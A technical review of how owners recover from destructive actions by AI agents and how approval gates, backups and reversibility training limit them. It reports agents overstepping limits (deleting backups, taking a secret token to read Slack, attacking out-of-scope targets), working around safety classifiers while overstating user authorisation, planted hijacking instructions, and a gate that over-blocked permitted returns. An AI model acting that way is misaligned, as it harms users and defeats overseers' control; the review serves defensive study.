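| Changed row, then a change to the same row | Same | Later value kept, agent's change not undone |

Staging a change in Git selects it for the next commit. Git uses the merge markers to recognize that a merge of two branches is in progress. Without them, the next commit would not record that the other branch had been merged. When the researchers checked for later work first, the undo stopped before removing the colleague's commit or the newer row. Two read-only tools changed nothing.

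After the table was deleted, the database matched its original state exactly, but someone's row was gone. A test that only compares the restored state with the original would count this loss as a success.

The browser tests are relevant to agents that operate the screen, because these agents may close a tab with an unfinished form in it. The researchers typed drafts into five kinds of editor, closed the tab and tried to get the text back.

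| Editor | Opening the address again, all browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box that saves nothing | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box that saves for the browser session | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Text box that saves only the first edit | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
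| Rich-text editor that saves nothing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same profile recovered only what the text box had saved on the computer, and restarting with a separate profile recovered nothing. Safari's results may partly reflect a different test method, because the researchers operated it through its ordinary windows and menus.

The experiments used only small amounts of synthetic data, and the later edits came one at a time. The researchers chose cases to test particular claims about undoing, so the results show how a repair can fail but not how often. The test setup also included the researchers' own code for saving copies, merging and checking, and an owner would have to provide the same protection.

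### Selective recovery

A three-way merge removes one edit from one file. Taser, a research system from 2005, attempted something similar for a whole computer after an intrusion. It recorded what programs did, traced which files the intruder had directly or indirectly affected, and restored those files while keeping legitimate changes. Retro (2010) also reran legitimate actions that the intrusion had influenced. If an intruder changed a settings file and a report program then read it, Retro could restore the settings and rerun the program to produce a correct report.

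*Ancora* (2025) applies a similar method to web applications. It returns the application to a clean snapshot, then replays the legitimate database transactions and file changes. In tests on ten applications with 20 real vulnerabilities, it was 99.9% accurate with up to 150 simultaneous connections. Recording slowed responses by up to 19.8%. It replayed about 111 database operations a second, so 100,000 legitimate operations would take roughly 15 minutes.

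Selective recovery would need much more detailed records than most workstation owners keep. An audit log may show that a program opened a file, but recovery also requires the file's old contents and the program's other inputs. The records must distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which is easier if the agent has its own account. Re-execution works best with programs that behave the same way each time. An agent might act differently on a second run, so replaying the saved results of a legitimate session would be safer than running the agent again.

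Git offers a limited version of this today. If the user and the agent commit their changes separately, the user can reverse the agent's commits and keep their own, and Git reports a conflict where later edits overlap. But Git doesn't track information copied outside the repository, such as a wrong figure that a colleague pasted from the agent's file into a presentation.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

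*EvoChain* (2024) explains that rollback reverts everything since a checkpoint. Compensation can target a single transaction, and it is often the only option at outside services. For example, a customer can cancel an airline ticket but can't roll back the airline's database.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern, the compensating actions run in reverse order. If T is a step, C is its compensating action and the fourth step fails, the sequence is:

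T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

The order in which the owner undoes an agent's actions matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent creates a cloud server, attaches a storage volume and points a web address at the server. To undo this, the owner removes the address, detaches the volume and then deletes the server. Deleting the server first would leave the address pointing at a machine that no longer exists.

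*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to groups of AI agents. It records each step's inputs and outputs, the action that would compensate for the step, and the other steps that depend on it. For a trip, the record includes booking numbers and cancellation deadlines. It is kept outside the model's context because a model may lose track of details in a long conversation.

Chang and Geng tested the system on planning problems. In one, a delayed flight disrupted preparations for a Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7, now an old model, made a new plan that left the oven unattended. The problem tests whether a system remembers its constraints but gives little evidence about cancelling real bookings. A compensating action can itself fail or cost money, so the owner should check its result before starting the next one.

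After an incident, the owner could keep the work from before the first harmful action, provided that nothing earlier was wrong. Zhai and colleagues studied a similar approach for users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, and goes back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a complete restart, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The method depends on correct labels for which actions have an exact inverse.

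### Backups that an agent can't destroy

All these methods need an earlier state that the agent hasn't damaged. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested backups of an agent's own memory, instructions and settings. Some backups belonged to the agent's user account and others to a protected account. Both kinds could be used to restore the originals when the attack damaged only those. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only those under the protected account survived. In a further test, protected backups restored the files after all eight attacks.

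Marking a backup as read-only isn't enough to protect it. In a related test, Chen and colleagues made one of the agent's files read-only. The agent's account could no longer write to the file directly, but it could turn write permission back on. It could also delete or replace the file, because an account that controls a folder can remove the files in it.

A backup therefore needs separate credentials. A backup server can fetch the laptop's files using a login that isn't stored on the laptop, or the laptop can use an add-only credential, like the one for sending logs. Cloud backups should be in a different account from the production system, since PocketOS's agent deleted a volume and its backups with one request. The owner also needs a copy of the backup's encryption key somewhere other than the laptop.

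A storage service with delayed deletion won't erase a backup until a set period has passed, even if the request comes from a stolen administrator login. The period should be longer than the owner might take to notice a problem. If a company keeps daily backups for 14 days and discovers that an agent has been corrupting records for three weeks, every remaining backup contains corrupted data. Keeping some monthly copies for a year costs little more and gives the company older records to compare with the current ones.

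The owner still has to choose which backup to restore. In Chen and colleagues' first test, every successful restore lost the one legitimate change made after the backup. If an incident is equally likely at any time of day, restoring the latest daily backup loses 12 hours of changes on average, while restoring the latest hourly backup loses 30 minutes. But the latest backup may already contain the damage, so the owner should check the transcript to see whether the trouble began before that backup was made.

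Somebody should regularly restore a backup to a separate machine, without using anything stored on the workstation. They should start the application, check that recent records are present and time the whole process, including finding the right person and password. The test machine should have no access to customers or payment services, because a restored online shop might resend old e-mails or charge cards again.

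## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Whoever sets up an agent can have software check whether each action could be undone before it runs. The software then allows the action, saves the current state before allowing it, asks the user, or refuses. According to CyberScoop, the five-country guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. It also says that a system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

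### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example on a workstation | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Listing the changes staged in Git | Run it |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Run it, then tell the user |
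| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Creating a table in a local database, where deleting it may leave a harmless remnant | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with a half-written form in it | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | E-mailing a customer list to an outsider | Never run it without explicit permission |

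R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the ability to write it back alone, and no outside observer. A private notes file with a recent snapshot meets all three. The same file in a folder shared with a client may not meet the third.

An action belongs to the class of its most serious effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. The class can also depend on the details of the request. A database command that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word isn't enough to put it in R0.

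Saving a copy first can move an action from R4 to R1 if the software confirms that the copy exists before the action runs. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy before every file overwrite, file deletion, settings change or database write, and asking a person about irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, no one may lower the class of an action that discloses data.

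The labels are less certain than they look in the table. Sufi's review matched only about half of the draft labels, and most of the disagreement was over the middle classes. He agreed with the draft label for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 and R3. A wrong R1 label does the most damage, because R1 lets an agent change things without asking. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept one there and moved the other 30 to more serious classes.

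Besides different assumptions about outside observers, Waghmare and Sufi point to disagreement about who can carry out the repair and whether to allow for a possible failure. Some suggested ratings were wrong. An AI assistant proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two independent experts would agree. An owner should check the R1 labels against their own machine, since they know who can see a file and whether a backup exists.

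Tools that use the Model Context Protocol can come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". These hints are a weak substitute for the classes because they can't express compensation. Relying on them instead of the register would have changed whether the agent asked for approval to use 61 of 481 tools. For 20 of those 61, the agent would have acted without the approval that the register required.

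### A test on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval gate to 2,158 recorded runs of the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 949 of the runs, the task included planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. From the recordings, they counted how often each rule would have paused the agent to ask for approval.

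| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate, with web reads treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session-aware gate treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page is one of these actions, even though it seems like only reading, because the address can contain data. If an agent opens an attacker's page with a password in the address, the attacker receives the password.

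All 11 additional attack actions depended on this treatment of web reads, and all were in one set of tasks, which simulated a workplace chat. Without this treatment, the gate did no better than the simple rule. The result is a good reason to control which websites an agent can open after it has read something private, but it is little evidence of whether the five classes themselves stop attacks.

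The gate didn't reduce interruptions either. It made 13 more requests than the simple rule in benign chat tasks and four fewer in office tasks. Of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving copies of files first removed only one request from the benign runs, because few of the actions were private file edits. It might help more with coding agents, which edit files far more often.

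A pause prevents an attack only if somebody then refuses the action, and the recordings can't show whether a user would have.

### Searching for an undo

POLAR, described by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, looks for a way back each time an agent proposes a change:

1. Beforehand, a person writes down which tools undo which others, under what conditions and at what loss.
2. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these rules for a series of steps that would undo it, given the current state of the system.
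3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores close to 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0.
4. The whole series gets the score of its weakest step.
5. If no series scores at least 0.80, POLAR blocks the action.

If three steps score 1, 0.95 and 0.60, the series scores 0.60 and POLAR blocks the action. Averaging the scores would give 0.85 and let the action through despite the doubtful last step.

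Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. In the shop tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are allowed to request, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

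Even the gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. When the researchers removed most of the undo rules, so that POLAR blocked almost every change, a small model on the airline tasks gained 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full rules. Perhaps weak agents did better when something stopped them from acting. The study measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and POLAR never carried out the undo steps it found.

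POLAR improves on a fixed label because its answer can change with the state of the system. It also gives a specific reason for each refusal, such as the lack of any tool that reverses a booking change. But both methods rely on what people have written about each tool. If they leave out that a tool also sends an e-mail, POLAR may approve an irreversible action.

### How well people approve actions

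Asking the user for permission helps only if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

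The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful with their own production database. Still, ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about quality and not safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one question about a whole plan than to dozens of questions about single commands.

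Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to check its requests for approval more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less. About a fifth often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

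The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. Developers who said they inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to report approving destructive commands or access to secrets without careful checking. An approval request that shows the effect of an action may therefore work better than one that shows only the command.

### Automatic approval

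Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed six that the testers had refused, so also requiring their approval for every command would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic was testing its own product. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, whereas an overeager action often looks like reasonable work. An earlier version missed nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%), a sample so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

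Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the branch's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on requests that were deliberately vague about the target or the risk, and it missed 81% of the unsafe actions. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different mix of tasks. Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that outside researchers have since got past the newer check too.

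An 89% catch rate still lets through 11 of every 100 dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Automatic approval is better than review by a tired user, but it misses some mistakes, so the agent's access should be narrow enough that the owner can recover from them.

### Running the command before deciding

Most checks judge the text of a command, which may not reveal what the command does. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but each project defines its own version, and a badly written one could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that takes a snapshot and then runs the command in a sandbox without network access. A model reads a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the result if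 the model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers used 682 tasks with various dangers and another 102 in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file. They paired each of the 102 with a safe task that used the same command.

| Approval method | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-danger tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
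| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its checker, so these aren't error rates for the product as Anthropic sells it. In the larger set, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%).

Another system in the comparison let the agent see its changes after each command and undo them. Harm in the larger set was 21.2%, slightly higher than with no approval. The researchers attribute this to credentials, which can't be recalled once sent. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is sound. Caper avoids the problem by blocking the network during the trial run, so it can't try out a command meant only to change a remote service. A malicious program could also behave well in the sandbox and cause harm later.

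### Severity and authorisation

The main objection to a reversibility rule is that a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it, as happened at PocketOS. Suppose an agent changes a setting and the online shop's checkout stops working. Restoring the setting takes seconds and is exact, but the sales are gone. If the harm grows steadily at a rate h, then

harm before reversal = h × (time to notice + time to reverse)

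At $200 an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for six hours and takes half an hour to fix costs $1,300. If an alarm alerts the user within ten minutes, the same fault costs about $133. The suggested policy for R1, to act and then tell the user, therefore works only if the user reads the message soon.

A single action can sharply increase the harm an agent is able to do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. One reason is the shell profile, a file of commands that run whenever a terminal opens. An agent that edits it could change its own permissions. The user could restore the file from a copy, but the agent may already have used the new permissions.

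Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't show whether the user wanted it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes in Australia for its user. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it couldn't undo. The user hadn't approved the removal and had no right to give away the other customer's place. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

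*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a strict definition of authorisation. A user's question doesn't count as authorisation, and neither does approval the agent seeks after acting. If a user asks how to publish a package and the agent publishes it, the agent has acted without permission.

Permission can also make an irreversible action acceptable, such as sending an e-mail that the user wrote and addressed. A rule that ignores permission can block acceptable actions, as POLAR did when it refused ordinary returns. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that if the protection repeatedly refuses actions wrongly, users may turn it off or give the agent broader permissions.

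An agent should be allowed to act alone only if the action is authorised, any harm before reversal stays below a set limit, and the owner can restore the earlier state. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues against adding the results of such checks into one score, because a good result on one could hide a failure on another. In its scheme, every mandatory check must pass, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

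On the example laptop, the rule might give these decisions:

| Proposed action | Authorised? | Possible harm before reversal | Recovery | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the checkout page in the agent's own copy of the project | Yes | Small | Exact, with a saved copy | Save a copy, then allow |
| Edit the shell profile to fix a missing setting | Unclear | Serious, since it may widen the agent's permissions | Exact, with a saved copy | Ask |
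| Publish the code library after the user asks how to do it | No | Serious, since other people may install it | None once they have | Explain the steps and ask |
| Send a password to an address that isn't on the approved list | No | Serious | None | Refuse |

An agent may act alone only in the first row, but that row covers most of a coding agent's work. A rule based only on reversibility would also have let it act alone in the second.

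The owner decides how much harm is acceptable, and the estimates may be wrong. The owner can at least measure how long an action takes to reverse.

### An acceptance test

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The owner also needs to meet the conditions for exact restoration and have a tested recovery method that protects later work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for AI agents used in government to have kill switches, rollback and a way to return to the last known safe state. Rehearsing an incident tests whether these measures work together.

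One person prepares the incident and another responds without knowing the details. On the example laptop, the preparation could be a script that the agent runs in a test copy of the project. The script:

- deletes some files and changes several rows in a test database
- uses a cloud key, created for the rehearsal and limited to an empty test account, to start a role session
- sends a fake password to a server that the company controls
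- adds an SSH key to a test server
- leaves a background job running
- posts a message in a test channel that a colleague reads.

While the incident is under way, the colleague also edits one of the affected files, so that the responder has later work to protect. The person who prepared the incident keeps a list of everything the script did and sets the time limits in advance. These results are invented:

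| Measurement | The clock stops when | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | No process or remote job from the session is running | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to revoke | The services refuse the old key, the role session and the added SSH key | 15 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Time to restore | The files and database are correct and the colleague's edit is still there | 2 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |

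All three clocks start when the responder receives the alarm. The time from the first harmful action to the alarm needs a separate measurement, because a faster repair doesn't help until someone notices the problem. The responder should also have to find the right emergency contact and log in from a clean machine, as in a real incident.

In the example, the deployment fails the rehearsal because the responder deactivated the cloud key after six minutes but didn't realise that the role session was still working. The company can add the missing step to its instructions and repeat the rehearsal with a different responder. Until the deployment passes, the agent shouldn't have a credential that can start role sessions.

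The last part of the test is a list of the effects that the responder could not undo:

- The outside server received the fake password.
- The colleague read the message.
- The role session could read everything in the test account for 38 minutes.

Next to each item, the owner writes the rule that would have stopped it in real use. For the password, this could be a network rule that blocks unlisted addresses. For the message, it could be an approval request that shows the text and the recipients. If the owner can't name a rule and wouldn't accept the loss, the agent shouldn't be able to take that action alone. The owner should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new credential or broader permissions.

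## Training agents to prefer reversible actions

An approval rule takes effect only after an agent proposes an action, but training can change what the agent proposes. Suppose two commands would both tidy a folder, one by moving the old files to the trash and the other by erasing them. A developer could reward the agent for choosing the trash. Researchers studied this idea years before language models used command lines, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

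### A penalty for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for its task:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. For d they propose relative reachability, the average loss of options:

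d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

R(x; s) describes how reachable state s is from state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s in any number of steps and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a computer has one file, which can be present, in the trash or deleted. In the baseline, the file is left where it was, and the agent can reach all three states from there.

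| State s | R from "present" (baseline) | R from "in the trash" | R from "deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the trash | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the file to the trash leaves all three states reachable, so the penalty is 0. Deleting it makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 2/3.

A discounted version also counts the effort of getting back. If each step multiplies reachability by 0.9 and every possible move takes one step, the penalty is about 0.03 for trashing and about 0.63 for deleting.

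The result depends heavily on β. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for freeing disk space, which it can do only by deleting the file. With β at 1, deletion still leaves the agent 1/3 of a point ahead, so it deletes the file. Raising β to 2 leaves deletion 1/3 of a point behind, so the agent doesn't delete it.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible step, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability does better, but only slightly when the objects are independent. Two files have nine combined states. The penalty is 2/3 for deleting one file and 8/9 for deleting both. After ten deletions it is 0.99998, so the tenth adds almost nothing. The plain average also treats a temporary file and the only copy of a thesis alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggest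 weighting some states more heavily, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on which world the agent's world is compared with, and a poor choice can create new bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example on a workstation |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people make | It stops the user from emptying the trash |
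| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work | It saves a file from a scheduled deletion, collects the reward, then puts the file back |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects | It schedules a deletion for midnight, when the file's loss will already be part of the baseline |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the agent crossed the room. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been irreversible. In another, agents rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back, so it broke as it would have without them.

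Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action avoided both problems. The researchers simulated what would happen next in both worlds to catch delayed effects. This baseline still has a weakness, because the agent isn't penalized for damage that inaction would also have caused. If an agent is halfway through a database migration and stopping would break the online shop, it isn't penalized for breaking the shop in some other way.

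In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the penalty was measured against a world in which the agent never acted, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising every change also discourages improvements that the user wants.

None of this transfers directly to a real computer. The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, and a simulator to predict the baseline. Twenty files with three possible states each have about 3.5 billion combined states.

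### Preserved goals, learned resets and rollback

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses goals in place of states. The agent has auxiliary goals besides its task, and the penalty for an action adds up how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve each one, up or down, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to have a certain file and to have free disk space. If deleting the file lowers the achievable score on the first from 10 to 0 and raises it on the second from 5 to 6, the penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. Dividing by 15, the total score achievable after doing nothing, gives about 0.73.

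Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the surprising finding from this work that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents behave conservatively. Designers may therefore not need to list everything worth preserving, but they still have to choose the size of the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust the penalty during use, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after safe ones.

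A different approach is to teach the agent to clean up. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return everything to its starting position. The second also learned to estimate its chance of success. When the estimate fell too low, the system stopped the first policy before it entered an irreversible state. As a result, people had to reset the experiment less often.

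Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combined a penalty with an actual undo:

1. After each action, the program waits a fixed number of steps to see whether the agent returns to the state it left.
2. A running average of the results, Φ, estimates the chance of returning after that action.
3. The agent's reward becomes r − λ × (1 − Φ), where λ sets the size of the penalty.
4. If the outcome looks much worse than the agent expected, the program puts the agent back in the previous state and applies a larger correction to its estimate.

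The researchers tested the method on two standard exercises. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, and the method cut falls by more than 99.8% and improved the average score by 55%. In Taxi, the agent picks up and delivers passengers on another small grid, and the method cut illegal actions by at least 99.9% and improved the total reward by 65.7%. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that the rollback mattered most.

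That makes the results less useful for a workstation, because a mail server can't recall a message the way a simulator can return an agent to its previous square. Φ also measures whether the agent did return, not whether it could have. An agent that renames a file and moves on would therefore count the renaming as irreversible, even though one command would undo it.

### What OpenAI trains

OpenAI has trained its coding agents for a narrower goal, protecting the user's work. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a session. A request such as "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run a command that erases those edits.

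While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool for the model to ask the user about conflicts.

On OpenAI's test of whether a model avoids destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 66%, GPT-5.2-Codex 76% and GPT-5.3-Codex 88%. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but noted that GPT-5.3-Codex still failed 12% of the time. The added instructions and general progress may also have contributed to the increase, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

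OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to revert their own changes after long sessions while leaving simulated user work in place. GPT-5.5 did this much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The skill depends on knowing who made each change. When OpenAI reran tasks from its staff with both models, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. An agent that makes this mistake during a clean-up could delete the user's work while trying to remove its own.

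For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to keep the protection without the extra cautious instructions it had given earlier models. It tested whether the models could finish difficult tasks without overwriting someone else's changes. The last column is the first score minus the second. If both scores come from the same runs, this is the share of runs that preserved the data but failed the task.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished the task | Preserved the data but failed the task |
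|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% | 41% |

A model that did nothing would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, but they safely finished the same number of tasks, so the model with the lower avoidance score was no more useful in this comparison.

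OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. Agents worked in realistic office software on tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a written list of situations in which the agent must ask the user before acting.

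| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Any of the outcomes tested | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

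Destructive actions disappeared from Astra's results, but the policy made no visible difference to how often Astra leaked data. This is awkward for someone planning a recovery, because a backup can repair many destructive actions but cannot undo a leak.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. When one user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

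### What is known about Claude

Anthropic's published results are harder to compare. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of destructive actions is 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, in a section on destructive actions in production, reports 0.3% for the final model. The two figures probably come from different tests, and neither is comparable with OpenAI's scores.

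Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but in rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found these cases and a few related ones in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. These results predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

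### Written principles

Both companies also train their models on documents that describe the behaviour they want. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to limit side effects, to favour steps that are easy to reverse, and to check with the user when the right course is unclear. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. Anthropic also suggests that an agent on a long task can make its choices clear and reversible, so that it can keep working while it waits for an answer.

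Both documents treat reversibility as one consideration among several, and the model has to judge how much it matters in each case. Neither document forbids irreversible actions. OpenAI says Astra's training included a large and varied set of examples showing how to apply the Model Spec.

### The argument for an explicit objective

The case for rewarding reversibility directly rests on four premises:

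1. Agents will keep making mistakes.
2. An agent can often tell which of its options someone could undo.
3. The option that someone could undo usually costs little more.
4. A reward for finishing the task doesn't by itself teach the agent to choose that option.

There is good evidence that agents will keep making mistakes. Astra's 34 serious flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. If that rate held elsewhere, a company that gave its agents 100 similar tasks a day would see a serious case about every 16 days.

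Whether agents know which actions can be undone is less certain. A capable model surely knows that `rm` erases a file and that moving it to the trash doesn't. Cases between those extremes are harder, as the disagreement over Waghmare and Sufi's tool labels showed. The answer also depends on facts about the particular machine, which PocketOS's agent got wrong. A trained preference for reversible actions would help most where the command makes it obvious whether the action can be undone.

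An agent that knows about a limit may still not respect it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered the limits of its task in its reasoning, yet often attacked targets outside them. This supports training the preference as well as the knowledge, though Astra may have behaved this way because it suspected a simulation.

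A reversible action is worth choosing when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss that an undo would prevent, is greater than the action's extra cost. If one deletion in 200 is a mistake and each mistake destroys $300 of work, the expected loss is $1.50 per deletion. Keeping an ordinary document in the trash for a month costs far less than a cent. Permanent deletion can be the better choice for a huge video archive on a full disk when the user wants the space back at once.

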